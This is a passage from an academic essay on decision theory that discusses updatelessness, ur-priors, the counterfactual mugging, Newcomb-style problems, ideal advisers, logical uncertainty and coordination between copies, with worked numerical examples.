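The usual objection to combining EDT with SIA is that it leads to certain losses. DiGiovanni takes an example from Briggs (2010), which involves a woman called Beauty. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and put her to sleep. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the awakenings apart. They offer her one bet before she goes to sleep and another each time she wakes. With round figures chosen to fit Briggs's pattern, the bets pay:

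| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet on waking | −$19 | +$6 each time, so +$12 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, she uses SIA and assigns tails a credence of 2/3. As an EDT agent, she expects to choose the same way on both awakenings, so she counts a gain of $12 if the coin landed tails. The second bet looks worth 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. The two bets together lose her $2 however the coin lands. The policy of taking the second bet was worth −$3.50 by the credences she had on Sunday.

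DiGiovanni replies that it depends on whether she could commit herself. If she could, she would have committed on Sunday to taking only the first bet, and so avoided the certain loss. If she could not, she has to decide when she wakes up, and the second bet is a good one given what she believes then. The fact that two reasonable choices add up to a loss does not show that either was a mistake. He makes the same distinction in the counterfactual mugging, where an agent that can commit in advance should commit to paying, but one that is "born into" the problem should refuse.

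In his essay on time-slice rationality, DiGiovanni complains that people appeal to losses of this kind even when there was no earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. No version of him, he writes, "floated around in a void before knowing whether they'd exist". This is a more serious problem for the ur-prior than for Beauty's case. Beauty had a Sunday self, and someone who thinks that people should respect their earlier plans can tell her to follow that self's plan. The creator's agent has no earlier self, so one could reject time-slice rationality altogether and still see no reason for this agent to perform the task.

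A defender of the ur-prior can answer that an agent doesn't have to abandon its current viewpoint to use it. If the ur-prior is read as a set of standards, it is part of how the agent thinks now, just as the doctor can still judge how common a disease is after she has seen the test. This explains how an agent can have such a perspective, but not yet why the agent should act on it. DiGiovanni says he sees no motivation for deciding as if one were still uncertain, since the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

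A better reply is that the creator has to account for the agent's reasoning when she predicts its choice. Suppose the agent reasons, "I exist, so my creation is settled and I can refuse." If this reasoning leads it to refuse, she will probably foresee the refusal and not build the agent. The agent can't reserve the reasoning for the case where it exists, because that is the only case in which it would ever use it. So no policy lets the agent refuse and still gives it a good chance of existing to do so.

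That is true, but an agent that has been built can reply that it already exists. If it refuses the task, it will be one of the rare refusers whom the creator misjudged, and it will be 10 units better off than if it had complied. As in the counterfactual mugging, the argument from wealth works only if one counts the cases that did not happen. Here the losers in those cases are agents that were never built, so they cannot care about losing.

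Each side accuses the other of assuming its conclusion. DiGiovanni says that a policy of leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes is best only by a prior that ignores what the agent can see, so calling the policy best "begs the question" in favour of updatelessness. Meacham had already answered the objection that an agent should choose what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the objection begs the question. Both accusations seem right. Meacham thinks a decision rule is justified by how well its advice fits our intuitions about cases. By that test, the hitchhiker case supports the ur-prior, and the case where a creator demands 98 units out of 100 counts against it.

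An agent might use the ur-prior for the coin but take its own existence for granted, though it is hard to draw a line between its existence and what it has observed. In the mugging, the worlds where the coin landed heads don't contain an agent that has just seen tails, so an agent that excludes every world without someone in exactly its present position has already updated on tails. A related point from the discussion of Paul Christiano's *EDT with updating double counts* is that excluding the worlds where you don't exist is itself a kind of updating, which changes nothing in normal situations but determines whether you act updatelessly in unusual ones.

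An alternative rule would let an agent set aside only what some earlier self did not know. The hitchhiker would then pay and the creator's agent would refuse, as many people would like. But this rule depends on the agent's actual past self again, so it again gives conflicting advice to the woman and her duplicate.

### What the ur-prior contains

The rule that an agent should use the credences it ought to have without evidence does not specify those credences. Meacham makes this point in the theory of belief, against the suggestion that if only one set of standards is rational, a person can correct her credences simply by adopting it. This suggestion asserts that a best set exists but does not identify it. The same omission is more troublesome in decision theory, because the counterfactual mugging has no solution until the credences are specified.

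For example, Nesov's coin is deterministic, so the Principal Principle cannot supply the credence of 1/2. Treating the possible starting conditions of the toss as equally likely might give 1/2, but there are many ways to divide up those conditions, and they may not all give the same credence.

Theories about the coin raise the same difficulty. Suppose two theories of how it behaves fit all the evidence anyone had before the toss. One is simpler and gives heads a probability of 0.02. The other fits better with the rest of physics and gives heads a probability of 0.001. Choosing an ur-prior requires weighing simplicity against unification, and Meacham allows that reasonable people may weigh them differently unless the evidence permits only one rational response. The agent should pay if its credence in heads is above 1/101, which requires giving the simpler theory a weight above about 47%.

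| Weight on the simpler theory | Credence in heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0124 | $25.24 |
| 40% | 0.0086 | −$13.14 |

These agents have seen the same coin land tails and have no other disagreement. A subjective Bayesian can accept that one should pay and the other should refuse, but an objective Bayesian has to say that at least one is mistaken, and needs a theory of simplicity to say which.

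The ur-prior must also cover people who only pretend to play the game. The reputation of Nesov's predictor for honesty is evidence, so the ur-prior cannot assume it. The agent can still use it, because a policy may prescribe paying only people with such a reputation. Whether the agent should adopt that policy depends on how likely the ur-prior makes a genuine predictor with that reputation, compared with a fraud who has the same reputation but always asks for $100 and never gives anyone $10,000. If the coin is fair, paying gains $4,950 on average from the genuine predictor and loses $100 to the fraud, so the agent should pay unless the fraud is more than 49.5 times as likely. The agent cannot learn this ratio from observation, because it would see the same thing in both cases.

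Even without evidence, an ur-prior that obeys the usual laws of probability must assign a credence of 1 to every logical truth. If the predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, such an ur-prior already gives the true digit a probability of 1. An agent that loses by that digit should then refuse to pay, although it would have paid after losing an ordinary coin toss. For the agent to pay in both cases, its ur-prior must be uncertain about facts that calculation could settle, so it can't be a standard probability function.

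An agent that isn't sure what its ur-prior should be could average over the candidates. Meacham similarly suggests that a person's evidential standards could reflect the credences they expect to be right. If the agent finds the two weightings in the table equally plausible, its average credence in heads is 0.0105, paying is worth $6.05, and it pays. But it makes this estimate now, with everything it has learned. If it sees the coin land tails and then decides that the theory favouring tails was more plausible all along, it would refuse to pay and could claim to be following its ur-prior. To rule this out, the agent would need some way to tell whether its judgment changed because it better understands what is plausible or because it remembers how the coin landed.

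## An idealised adviser as the reference point

An agent that has seen the coin land tails may not trust its own opinion about how plausible heads was all along, and could defer to someone with better judgment. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a version of this to Meacham, in which the "initial credences" of cohesive decision theory are those of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. Ideal observer theories in ethics hold that an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Meacham notes that Whitcomb's reading would make cohesive decision theory a kind of ideal observer theory of prudence, which concerns what serves the agent's own ends. The agent could also use the ideal subject's initial utilities, a version Meacham jokingly calls the "WW(baby)JD?" theory.

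The suggestion doesn't specify what the ideal subject knows. If he comes into existence beside the agent just after the toss, even his first credences rule out heads. If he starts with no evidence, his first credences are much like an ur-prior.

### Advisers who know different things

Suppose the agent in the counterfactual mugging consults an adviser with excellent priors and no evidence. This adviser gives heads a credence of 1/2 and tells the agent to pay. An adviser with the same priors who shares the agent's evidence knows that the coin landed tails and tells the agent to refuse. An adviser who knows every relevant fact also tells it to refuse. None of the three reasons badly, and each is ideal in some respect.

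The adviser who knows the most isn't always the best one to follow, because an agent often can't tell what he would say. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe three closed boxes, of which the agent may take one. The middle box contains $9. One of the outer boxes contains $10 and the other is empty, but the agent doesn't know which is which. An adviser who could see inside would never recommend the middle box, yet the agent should take it, because guessing between the other two is worth only $5 on average. Spencer and Wells say that the agent *objectively* ought to take the box with $10 and *rationally* ought to take the one with $9. An all-knowing adviser sets the objective standard, which can guide an agent only when the agent can work out what the adviser would recommend.

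### The well-informed friend

In Newcomb's problem the agent can do this, because a friend who had looked inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. Scientific American (1974) asked about a similar case, in which one learns that other people can see into the box from the far side. The philosopher George Schlesinger defended two-boxing that year because, according to the online introduction *Newcomb's Problem*, he thought voluntary choices were inherently unpredictable. The argument from the friend doesn't need this premise, since she would give the same advice even if the predictor had never made a mistake.

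Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds the argument persuasive and calls the principle behind it General Preference Reflection. It says that if you prefer A to B on the supposition of each possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. One motivation is that agents who violate the principle can't carry out their own plans. Suppose an EDT agent chooses one box, then learns what is inside, and may change its choice for a $10 fee. Beforehand, it most prefers to take one box and not switch. Once it knows the contents, it will pay the $10 to get another $1,000.

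An updateless agent violates the principle without having this problem. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box is a far better policy by the prior than always taking both. Yet always taking both is worth $1,000 more whether we suppose the second box is full or empty. A UDT agent that planned to leave the $1,000 would still leave it after looking, so nobody could charge it a fee for switching. The argument from failed plans therefore does not count against UDT. A defender of the principle can still say that better-informed advice should prevail, but that claim is incompatible with UDT.

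In the counterfactual mugging, the friend can give the agent no further guidance. If she knew the coin had landed heads, she would favour the policy of paying, and if she knew it had landed tails, she would favour the policy of refusing. Her advice depends on the result of the toss, so General Preference Reflection does not apply, and the agent already knows the result anyway.

Some two-boxers have reason to doubt the principle too. Spencer and Wells imagine a white button and a black button, each connected to a box. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects the agent not to choose and left the other empty. Pressing either button with the right hand earns an extra $5, but she predicts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed ones with only 50%. A right-handed press is therefore worth 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15 on average, and a left-handed one is worth $50. A friend who could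 see the money would always recommend the right hand, because it earns $5 more on the same button wherever the money is, but Spencer and Wells think the agent should use its left.

They still favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. On their view, the informed perspective should guide an agent only if the agent can know which of its options is best, and would still know this after settling on that option. This condition holds for the boxes but not for the buttons, because an agent that settles on white should expect the money to be behind black.

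Schwarz retells a different counterexample from Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. A soldier can spend her money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. Armour would greatly improve her chance of survival. Suppose a time-traveller tells her whether she will survive. Ahmed thinks armour is a waste of money if she hears that she will die, and that she no longer needs it if she hears that she will live. She would prefer drink after either answer, though she should clearly buy armour if nobody has told her anything.

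Schwarz doubts that the news would have this effect. If the soldier hears that she will die and decides against armour, she should think it likely that the fatal blow is one that armour would have stopped, so she can hardly be content with her decision. If she hears that she will live, and doesn't mind being injured, she might reasonably choose either option. She therefore can't say in advance what she would prefer, and the principle does not apply. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about the soldier divide along the same lines as their intuitions about Newcomb's problem, in which case the example won't change anyone's mind.

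A one-boxer could also deny that the all-knowing friend has anything to report. Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that if EDT is true and options have objective values, it is sometimes impermissible to choose an option that one is certain is objectively best. They disagree about what follows, and one of them is inclined to conclude that options have no objective values. This reply works only against a friend who knows everything. As Schwarz points out, General Preference Reflection can also be about mundane questions, and a friend who has only looked in a box has something to report whether or not options have objective values.

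Two-boxers also have a reply to the argument from wealth, which is that one-boxers are richer only because they had better opportunities. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges this reply with a case in which Jones can press button M or button O. O always pays $1,000. A chip in Jones's brain detects a pattern that must occur before he can decide to press M. Whenever it occurs, Black reprograms the machine so that either button also pays $1,000,000. A friend who could read the chip would tell Jones to press O whatever it showed. But Jones is able to press M, and Black has made it impossible for him to do so without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get it, even if he pressed O and left with $1,000. The argument assumes, as many philosophers do in debates about free will, that someone who stands ready to interfere can remove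 an opportunity without ever interfering.

In another essay, Ahmed proposes to count something as an opportunity if the agent's confidence in it depends on what the agent currently intends. By this measure, one-boxers and two-boxers have the same opportunities. Spencer, reviewing the collection containing the essay, objects that one could then give poor people the opportunity to become rich merely by deluding them into thinking that hard work would make them rich. This seems a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't refute the argument about Jones.

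The friend compares the agent's options given what is already in the box. She doesn't consider how the agent's way of choosing affected what the predictor put there. Someone who thinks that effect matters will want an adviser who hasn't looked in the box.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

So far the advisers have differed in what they have observed, but they can also differ in how well they reason. Suppose that Nesov's predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi that nobody has looked up. She calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. The rules are otherwise the same, with odd replacing tails and even replacing heads.

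Half of the ten digits are even, so before the calculation a sensible agent would give "even" a credence of about 1/2 and, as with the coin, favour paying if the digit is odd. But an adviser who knows all of mathematics gives "even" a credence of 0 before seeing any evidence, as does an ur-prior that obeys the usual laws of probability, so he advises refusing. A less capable adviser who can't calculate the digit advises paying.

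| Adviser | After losing the coin toss | After losing on the digit |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence, can't calculate the digit | pay | pay |
| No evidence, knows all mathematics | pay | refuse |
| Shares the agent's evidence | refuse | refuse |

The usual threshold applies when the adviser is neither totally ignorant nor certain. If he has only a rough method of calculation, he still advises paying unless the result leaves him more than about 99% confident of "odd".

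Paying is harder to defend in one respect when the outcome depends on the digit instead of a coin. The coin could have landed heads, or at least we can easily imagine it, but the digit could not have been even. An agent that pays therefore gives up $100 for a benefit in an impossible world.

An adviser can give the digit a credence of 1/2 only if it has some way of handling logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts that calculation alone could settle. Ordinary agents face such uncertainty constantly. Spencer and Wells describe a firefighter who has worked out the expected value of entering a burning building by each of three doors, then loses the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9, and that one of the others scored 10 and the other 0, but not which. She has no time to repeat the calculation, so she should take the middle door. An adviser who could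 instantly redo the calculation from the firefighter's credences would instead send her through the door that scored 10.

The firefighter's uncertainty is a limitation that she would be glad to overcome. Someone who pays after losing on the digit treats a similar limitation as part of the right standpoint, even after learning the digit, and this needs a separate defence.

Perfect reasoning also makes it harder to evaluate an agent's options. If the agent is a computer program, an adviser who knows all mathematics and has the program's code and input can calculate its choice before advising it. To evaluate any other choice, he has to suppose something he can prove false. Schwarz notes a related problem for EDT, whose conditional probabilities may be undefined for someone who knows all the facts, including what they will do.

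### Choosing a policy at an early stage of reasoning

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) proposes a way for an agent to be updateless about some logical facts without being completely ignorant. The proposal uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes. It works like a betting market, in which simple programs trade on the claims and the prices serve as probabilities.

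Let Pₙ stand for the inductor's probabilities after n steps. Instead of running all n steps and then picking the best action, the agent stops at a much earlier step, f(n), and uses the probabilities it has then to pick a policy:

π* = argmax_π E_f(n)(U | policy = π), then do π*(Pₙ)

E_f(n) is an expected value calculated from the early probabilities. Each policy is a program that takes the later probabilities, Pₙ, and returns an action. The formula has the same form as UDT 1.1, with the early stage of reasoning as the prior and the results of further reasoning as the observation. (It leaves out a detail of the proposal, which is that the agent occasionally tries a policy at random in order to learn what it does.)

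Suppose the agent can reason for 1,000,000 steps and needs 500 of them to calculate the digit of pi. If it chooses its policy at step 20, roughly the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,000, it can't yet tell whether the digit is odd. As long as its credence in "even" is near 1/2, it adopts the policy of paying if the digit is odd. It then calculates the digit, finds it is odd, and pays. If it waits until step 1,000, the square root of 1,000,000, it already knows the digit is odd and adopts a policy of refusing.

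Choosing early also helps in a case called Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor in Newcomb's problem has less computing power than the agent. She fills the opaque box if she is, say, at least 95% confident that the agent will take only that box. The agent can repeat her calculation and so work out what is in the box before opening it. An agent that does this before choosing a policy takes both boxes, and she learns to expect that. An agent that chooses its policy early enough for her to simulate the choice can adopt one-boxing, and she will then fill the box. So reasoning too far before giving advice can make an adviser's advice worse, judged by the agent's own prior.

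If the choice is made too early, the adviser may know too little mathematics to make it well. A reader, Stuart Armstrong, asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide at once how to respond. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs would not be good enough to recognise such problems or respond to them sensibly. To work out that paying is worth $4,950, an adviser needs to know that half the digits are even and that half of 10,000 is more than half of 100. An adviser who knows no mathematics may give these claims any probability. He doesn't know the digit, as the proposal requires, but he also lacks the knowledge that makes a credence of 1/2 sensible.

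The agent therefore has to choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs but early enough not to know the digit. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it provides no principle for choosing f. If f grows more slowly, the agent can pay when the digit is easier to calculate, but it must also take crazier possibilities seriously, and its policies take longer to become reasonable.

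Richard Ngo later suggested using a still earlier stage, f(f(n)), to decide how to use the stage at f(n). Another commenter, Martín Soto, replied that more layers would give more protection against learning too much but would also leave more to a very early and silly chooser. He thought the problem had no general solution, because to know exactly which information to leave out, an agent must either have thought about it at length, and so already learned too much, or have started with the right prior by luck. Demski preferred to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. That may work in practice, but it takes the answer from people's intuitions about cases rather than from the early stage of reasoning.

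DiGiovanni directs his remark about a self floating in a void specifically at updatelessness about logic. Without such a self, there are no earlier wishes to honour. The remark fits another of Demski's examples, in which a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent has to choose its policy before it works out that it exists. If its starting axioms already describe it, no stage of its reasoning is early enough to make that choice.

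The objection is weaker in the case of the digit of pi. Someone who has just calculated the digit didn't know it a minute ago, and if she had known about the game then, she would have had reason to bind herself to paying. She therefore has an earlier self whose wishes she could honour. DiGiovanni can still reply that she wasn't bound, and that what she should do now depends on what she knows now. But that is his general objection to updatelessness, which applies equally to the coin. His special complaint about logic works only when the agent has always known the fact, or when its actual past self never knew as little as the early stage requires.

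### Ideal advisers in ethics

Philosophers who analyse goodness or reasons by appeal to an ideal adviser also have to decide what that adviser is like. In 1952, Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Peter Railton's 1986 account concerns what is good for a particular person, and its adviser is that same person, fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

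Railton's adviser considers what the actual person should want, not what the adviser would want for himself. Michael Smith emphasised this difference in the 1990s with the example of a squash player who is furious after losing badly. If the player were perfectly rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But if the actual player walks over, he will hit his opponent, so a good adviser would tell him to leave.

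Smith's idea of an adviser also applies to commitments. Under cohesive decision theory, Meacham's alcoholic should go to the bar, because the theory evaluates each strategy by assuming she will follow it. An adviser in Smith's sense would take into account the 80% chance that she will drink and tell her to stay at home. His advice is better because he knows more about her, so the case doesn't support using an adviser who knows less.

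David Sobel's main objection to ideal advisers, published in 1994, mostly does not apply here. He argued that to compare the lives open to a person, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. No single mind could do this, he argued, because someone who has experienced many lives can't also know what it is like to live one of them without having known any other. In most of the problems discussed here, the outcomes are sums of money, which an adviser can compare without such knowledge. The objection does apply when a policy's value depends on how good it is to exist, as it did for the agent whose creator demanded an unpleasant task.

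In 1995 Connie Rosati raised a different worry, that becoming fully informed might change a person so much that she would no longer have authority over her former self. For commitments, the worry is serious if the adviser supplies the values. It is milder if the agent keeps its own utilities and borrows only the adviser's credences, as in Meacham's second formula, since people sensibly defer to experts whose beliefs differ from theirs. But part of the appeal of paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is that the hitchhiker would have made the commitment *herself*. If the commitment is one that an adviser with flawless priors who was never in the desert would have made, she can reply that it isn't hers, and she needs some other reason to honour it.

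David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why an adviser's responses should have to be idealised. Usually we care about ideal conditions because they make a judgment more likely to be correct. We trust a witness more if the light was good, because good light helped her see what happened, and what happened did not depend on what she saw. Enoch argues that philosophers who think an ideal adviser's responses *make* something good can't give this explanation, because on their view there is no independent fact for the adviser to get right.

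A decision theorist can partly answer Enoch. How often predictors keep their word is an independent fact, and so is whether a coin is fair. An adviser with better priors is more likely to be right about both, so there is good reason to prefer his credences to an infant's. But the same reasoning favours an adviser who also knows how the coin landed and what the digit is, so accuracy can't explain why the ideal adviser should be ignorant of exactly these facts.

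The advisers can't settle among themselves whom the agent should consult, because each would recommend someone with the same information as himself. An adviser who hasn't seen the toss expects an agent that follows advice like his to gain $4,950 on average, so he would tell it to consult someone equally uninformed. One who has seen tails expects that advice to cost the agent $100, so he would send it to someone who has seen tails too. Whoever appoints the adviser has therefore already decided whether the result should count. An adviser who hasn't seen the result can still correct a foolish credence, but the reason for keeping it from him has to come from somewhere else, such as the fact that the predictor's behaviour depends on the agent's whole policy. If that is a good reason, the agent can leave the result out of its own calculation without consulting anyone.

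## Coordinating with copies

So far, an agent's policy has mattered mostly because a predictor responds to it. It can also matter because another agent, such as a copy, follows the same policy. Meacham presents cohesive decision theory as a way to coordinate one person's actions at different times, and suggests that one might want to coordinate different agents similarly. Whether copies can coordinate this way depends on what they have observed, which prior they use and whose interests they care about.

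### Copies with the same observations

In the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Being updateless makes no difference there, because neither copy has learned anything about the other's move. To cooperate, an agent has to treat its choice as determining its copy's choice, or at least as evidence of it.

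A CDT agent does neither, so it defects, but before the copying it has reason to bind itself to cooperating. The copy would inherit the commitment, so making it would cause both to cooperate, and each would get 2 instead of 1. Once the copy exists, the same commitment would fix only the agent's own move and lower its payoff by 1. Updateless CDT defected in the earlier comparison of theories because neither copy's decision rule was a physical cause of the other's. The agent's self from before the copying is a cause of both, so a CDT agent that used this self as its reference point should cooperate.

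### Copies with different observations

An earlier perspective also matters for EDT agents when one copy learns something that the other doesn't. If the copies move in turn, the second sees the first one's move before choosing. If the first has cooperated, the second gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. An EDT agent that has updated on the first move defects, since its choice is no longer evidence about that move. The first copy can predict this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, and both get 1.

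Before the copying, the agent had an even chance of either role. Cooperating when moving first and answering cooperation with cooperation when moving second was worth 2. Cooperating when moving first but defecting when moving second was worth 1.5, the average of 0 and 3, and defecting in both roles was worth 1. The agent would therefore have bound both copies to cooperate.

The second copy is in much the same position as someone who sees a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem, with the first copy as the predictor. To coordinate, the copies must believe that their choices are linked, and the second must also judge its policy by a prior that is uncertain about the first copy's move.

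### The absent-minded driver

A person with a poor memory can face a similar problem on her own. In a puzzle that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, a driver must take the second exit from a motorway to get home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, and if she takes neither she has to stay at a motel. The junctions look alike, and at the second she won't remember passing the first. In *The Absentminded Driver*, Schwarz (2008) sets the payoffs at 4 for home, 0 for the first exit and 1 for the motel.

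The driver can't plan to act differently at the two junctions, but she has coins with various biases and can toss one at each junction she reaches. If she continues with probability b, she gets home with probability b(1 − b) and ends up at the motel with probability b². Her policy is worth

4b(1 − b) + b² = 4b − 3b²

Her expected payoff is highest at b = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always exiting gives 0 and always continuing gives 1, so she does better by randomising.

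A UDT agent sticks to this calculation while driving. *Another attempt to explain UDT* uses the example of someone who wakes up not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and describes the attitude behind UDT this way: "You're all your copies at once." Likewise, the driver can regard herself as choosing for both junctions.

Updating on having reached a junction can lead her to a different answer. For each trip that takes her to the first junction, she reaches the second with probability b. Under the self-indication assumption, her credence that she is at the first is therefore 1/(1 + b). At the first junction she can expect 4b − 3b², and at the second 4 − 3b. If she follows EDT, she assumes that she uses the same coin at both, and the policy looks worth

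(4b − 3b² + b(4 − 3b)) / (1 + b) = 2(4b − 3b²) / (1 + b)

The maximum is now at b ≈ 0.53. The numerator is twice the policy's original value because it counts the trip once from each junction. The denominator is the expected number of junctions she reaches, and dividing by it makes leaving early look better than it is. If she switches to b ≈ 0.53, the expected payoff of the whole trip falls from 1.33 to about 1.28, even though she could have foreseen everything she learned on the road.

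Schwarz solves this by changing her credences. On the "halfer" view he favours, reaching a junction gives her no evidence about how the coin lands at the first one, and her credence that she is at the first is 1 − b/2. The EDT calculation then gives 4b − 3b² again, so she keeps the 2/3 coin without being updateless. Oddly, though, supposing that she is at the first junction and hasn't yet tossed the coin, she must be only 50% confident that it will land on "continue", even though the chance of that is 2/3.

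Robert Aumann and colleagues, whose 1997 reply Schwarz discusses, keep the credence of 1/(1 + b) but hold fixed what the driver would do at the other junction. If she expects to continue there with probability c, choosing b now is worth

(4b − 6bc + 4c) / (1 + c)

She should continue for certain if c is below 2/3 and exit for certain if it is above. Only 2/3 is stable, meaning that if she expects to use it, she has no reason to do anything else. But every choice is then worth 8/5, so she has no reason to prefer 2/3 either. Schwarz asks how she could be certain that she will use the 2/3 coin if she is indifferent between all the coins.

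### What CDT can recover without being updateless

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer investigate how far Aumann's kind of solution extends. The "ex ante optimal policy" is the one with the highest expected value before the agent finds itself in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might simulate the agent to see what it will do, so the agent might itself be the simulation. A CDT agent that gives this a credence of 1/2, and wants the real agent to be rich, finds taking one box better by

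0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

If it is the simulation, its choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box.

The same idea works with a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. One can model her as tossing a coin, simulating the agent on tails and deciding at random whether to fill the box on heads. On average, there are then two real choices for every simulated one, so the agent has a credence of 1/3 that it is being simulated. Taking one box is still better by about $332,667.

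Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that when an agent interacts only with exact copies of itself, the policy that is best in advance is always *ratifiable* for a CDT agent with credences of this kind: an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to deviate. Cooper and colleagues show that this also holds for predictors and other agents that resemble the agent less closely, whenever their behaviour is a differentiable function of the agent's policy, so that a small change in the policy produces a roughly proportional change in their behaviour.

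However, other policies may be ratifiable too. A policy qualifies if no small shift towards any single action would raise its value in advance. For the driver, only b = 2/3 meets this condition. Cooper and colleagues also describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in which Theodora wakes twice with no memory of the first time and has to cooperate on both occasions for it to count. The twins reason similarly, so Theodora is more likely to cooperate if Dorothea is. With the payoffs they chose, three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea:

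| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0.88 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |

The top row shows the best available policy and the bottom row shows the worst. An agent that chooses by its prior picks a 0.88 probability of cooperating, but a CDT agent that expected to cooperate with probability 0.36 would have no reason to change.

The result also fails in some cases where the others' behaviour changes abruptly as the agent's policy changes. Cooper and colleagues report that in these cases no reasonable theory of where one is located would always make the best policy acceptable to CDT. Their method also still needs a reference point, because the best policy is chosen using probabilities given in the problem description, like the 1/2 for heads in Nesov's coin problem. They evaluate policies as an EDT agent would, and note that a CDT evaluation would depend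 on when it takes place. For example, if the predictor read the agent's DNA at birth, any later self that followed CDT would still recommend taking two boxes.

The approach also assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the million. If each cared only about its own money, the simulation would have nothing to gain from either choice and the real agent would want both boxes.

### Copies that care only about themselves

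The clearest case of this problem involves no predictor. A machine is about to copy an agent that cares only about its own money. Someone will then toss a fair coin. On heads copy A may pay $1 to give copy B $10, and on tails B may pay $1 to give A $10. Before the copying, the agent thinks it is equally likely to end up as the payer or the receiver, so a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50

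Before the coin lands, the agent would gladly bind itself to this policy. But once the coin has landed, a selfish payer refuses, because it would lose $1 for someone else's benefit.

An agent can lose the chance to bind both copies even before the toss. A CDT agent that bound itself just after the copying would expect to lose 50 cents on average, because its commitment would not cover the other copy. An EDT agent would still bind itself at that point, because its commitment would be good evidence that the other copy was making the same one.

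The discussion under Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Where do selfish values come from?* includes a similar case, in which one copy chooses between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, an egoist would want its later self to choose the 2 units, but a later self that was still an egoist would take the 1. The egoist therefore has reason to become a different kind of agent before it is copied. The copy that benefits really exists, unlike the winner in the counterfactual mugging, but that makes no difference to a chooser who doesn't care about it.

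Dai's post asks how an agent could be selfish at all. Human values seem to refer to the person who has them, yet nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. He considers three designs:

- The agent values its own perceptions, as AIXI does, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent.
- The agent has fixed values that include a detailed description of one individual, itself.
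- The agent starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Dai points out that an agent that values its perceptions refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, as does an agent whose concern narrows as it learns. Neither is "reflectively consistent", since each would choose to change itself if it could. An agent with a built-in description of itself avoids this problem, but humans have no such description. One reader replied that values could refer to whoever holds them, just as the same file path refers to different data on different computers. That seems a fair account of ordinary selfishness, but copying an agent with such values produces two agents that want different things.

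Suppose that both copies would follow the same policy and that the coin has landed heads, so A can choose to pay. The policy's value to A depends on whose money A cares about and on whether A evaluates the policy as if the result of the toss were still unknown.

| Whose money counts | Value of paying if the toss is left open | Value of paying if the toss is known |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A's | $4.50 | −$1 |
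| The payer's, whichever copy that is | −$1 | −$1 |
| Both copies' | $9 | $9 |

A now knows the result, so from its present standpoint it should refuse unless it cares about both copies. From its standpoint just before the copying, it should pay, provided that the values used are the ones it had then, as well as the credences. With an ur-prior and A's present values, it should pay if it cares about copy A whatever role that copy ends up in, but not if it has come to care only about the copy that has seen what it has seen. An adviser's recommendation likewise depends on whether he knows the result and whose interests he serves.

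So leaving one's observations out of one's credences doesn't secure the $4.50 if those observations have already changed one's values. Dai raises the possibility that a person could treat such a change as a mistake and rewind her values to an earlier point. If she rewound them to before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Rewinding them only to just before the copying would leave her selfish towards strangers but not towards her copy. Dai also considers freezing her present values or keeping her inconsistent way of deciding, but doesn't conclude which option is right. It is hard to see how she could use a theory of credences to choose among them.

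### One strategy for every possible agent

Agents that never shared a past might still coordinate through an ur-prior. Meacham's *global cohesive decision theory*, which he sketches in a footnote, is a rule for doing this. A global strategy, GCS, assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. An agent finds the best global strategy and performs its own part in it. The value of a global strategy is

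GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) · u(wⱼ)

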